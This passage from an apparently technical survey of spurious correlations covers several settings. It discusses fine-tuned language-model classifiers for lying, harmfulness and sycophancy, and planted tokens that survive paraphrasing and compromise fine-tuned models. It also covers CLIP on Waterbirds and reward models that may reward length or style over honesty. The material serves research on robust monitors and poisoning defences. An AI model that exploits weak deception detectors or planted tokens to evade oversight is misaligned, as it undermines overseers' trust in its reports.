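For fine-tuned models, the strengths correctly predicted the winner in 92.4% of the pairs that were not used to calculate them. The language of a passage was among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect them could easily learn some other feature that was common in its training examples.

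Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned model rely on it more. This fits the theoretical result that inputs and labels alone cannot identify the core feature, because the prompt supplies the missing information. Prompting hardly affected probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal signals. With a 27-billion-parameter model, prompting worked even when lying was the intended feature.

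According to the post, its human author relied heavily on AI tools to run the experiments, did not review the code in detail, and thinks there is around an 80% chance that the overall story is correct.

Another approach is to clean the training text. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* proposes paraphrasing it to filter out spurious tokens. In a Brown University thesis, Mateos Salles found that neither paraphrasing nor grammar correction reliably removed these tokens, and that the remaining ones were enough to compromise the fine-tuned model. Paraphrasing is also unlikely to remove a correlation with a text's topic, because a good paraphrase preserves the topic.

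*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) works on the training updates instead. It treats each example's gradient as the sum of a task part and a shortcut part, and describes this split as a modelling assumption that the rest of the method depends on.

Shaib et al. (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that language models had also learned a correlation that nobody planted, between sentence structure and subject area. The effect appeared in OLMo-2-7B, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o on part of FlanV2, a collection of training instructions. Llama-4-Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so having experts does not always prevent the problem. Without a matching model that lacks experts, we can't tell whether they made it better or worse. Shaib et al. recommend more varied sentence structures within each subject area, which changes the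 data rather than the objective or the network.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, of which CLIP is the most studied, learn from images paired with text. When Nadir and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to CLIP's features for Waterbirds, reweighting the groups was enough to raise worst-group accuracy from 58.1% to 79.4%. The features therefore contain enough information about the birds to reach the higher accuracy, but an ordinary classifier trained on them still relies on the background, despite CLIP's broad training.

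*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) adapts such models without group labels for the training data. It fits a linear layer that predicts inferred groups instead of classes, correcting for how common each group is, and then combines the weights into one output per class. The paper reports that this works on five benchmarks. Groups have their own outputs during training, as in the classification tree, but the finished classifier is an ordinary linear layer, as in MEDRO after it averages its heads.

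Training on image-text pairs may itself offer some protection against spurious correlations. Mateos Salles found that CLIP's training objective, which matches each image to its caption, was robust to planted tokens. This differs from the Waterbirds test, in which researchers fit a classifier to biased labels after CLIP has been trained.

These results all concern CLIP-type models, mostly used as classifiers. They do not measure how much newer models that answer questions about images rely on backgrounds or on objects that usually appear together, or whether larger models and better prompts reduce that reliance. The closest evidence on size and prompts comes from the text experiments, where a 24-billion-parameter model still relied on planted tokens, but naming the intended feature in the prompt often helped.

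### Reward models

A reward model gives a score $r$ to each answer a language model writes, and training then steers the language model towards high scores. People usually supply pairs of answers and mark the better one. The standard loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{worse}}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the better answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs, a reward model that only measures length gets 70% of all pairs right and every pair with a shorter better answer wrong. This is the same failure as a bird classifier that uses only the background.

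Shuieh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on preferences sometimes learned only to write longer answers. The Redwood post adds indirect evidence. When its researchers trained reward models on confounded features, the features' strengths were fairly similar to those in their main experiments. If this also holds for the weakest features, a reward model could learn a prominent style instead of honesty whenever the two occur together in its training pairs.

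*UNMASK* also applied its search for shortcuts to RewardBench2, a collection of preference data for testing reward models. This qualitative case study suggests that the search works on such data, but it does not report accuracy before and after a remedy. Neither work measures how group-robust training, causal training or a changed architecture affects a reward model, and neither studies a reward model that a company used to train a released system.

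Group DRO would be easy to apply to answer length. Researchers could form the groups by counting words, without manual labelling, putting pairs whose better answer is longer in one group and the rest in another. They would then minimise the higher of the two groups' losses. But longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more useful information, and balancing the groups could teach the reward model to undervalue it. To apply Group DRO to style, researchers would first have to decide which differences between answers count as style and which as quality.
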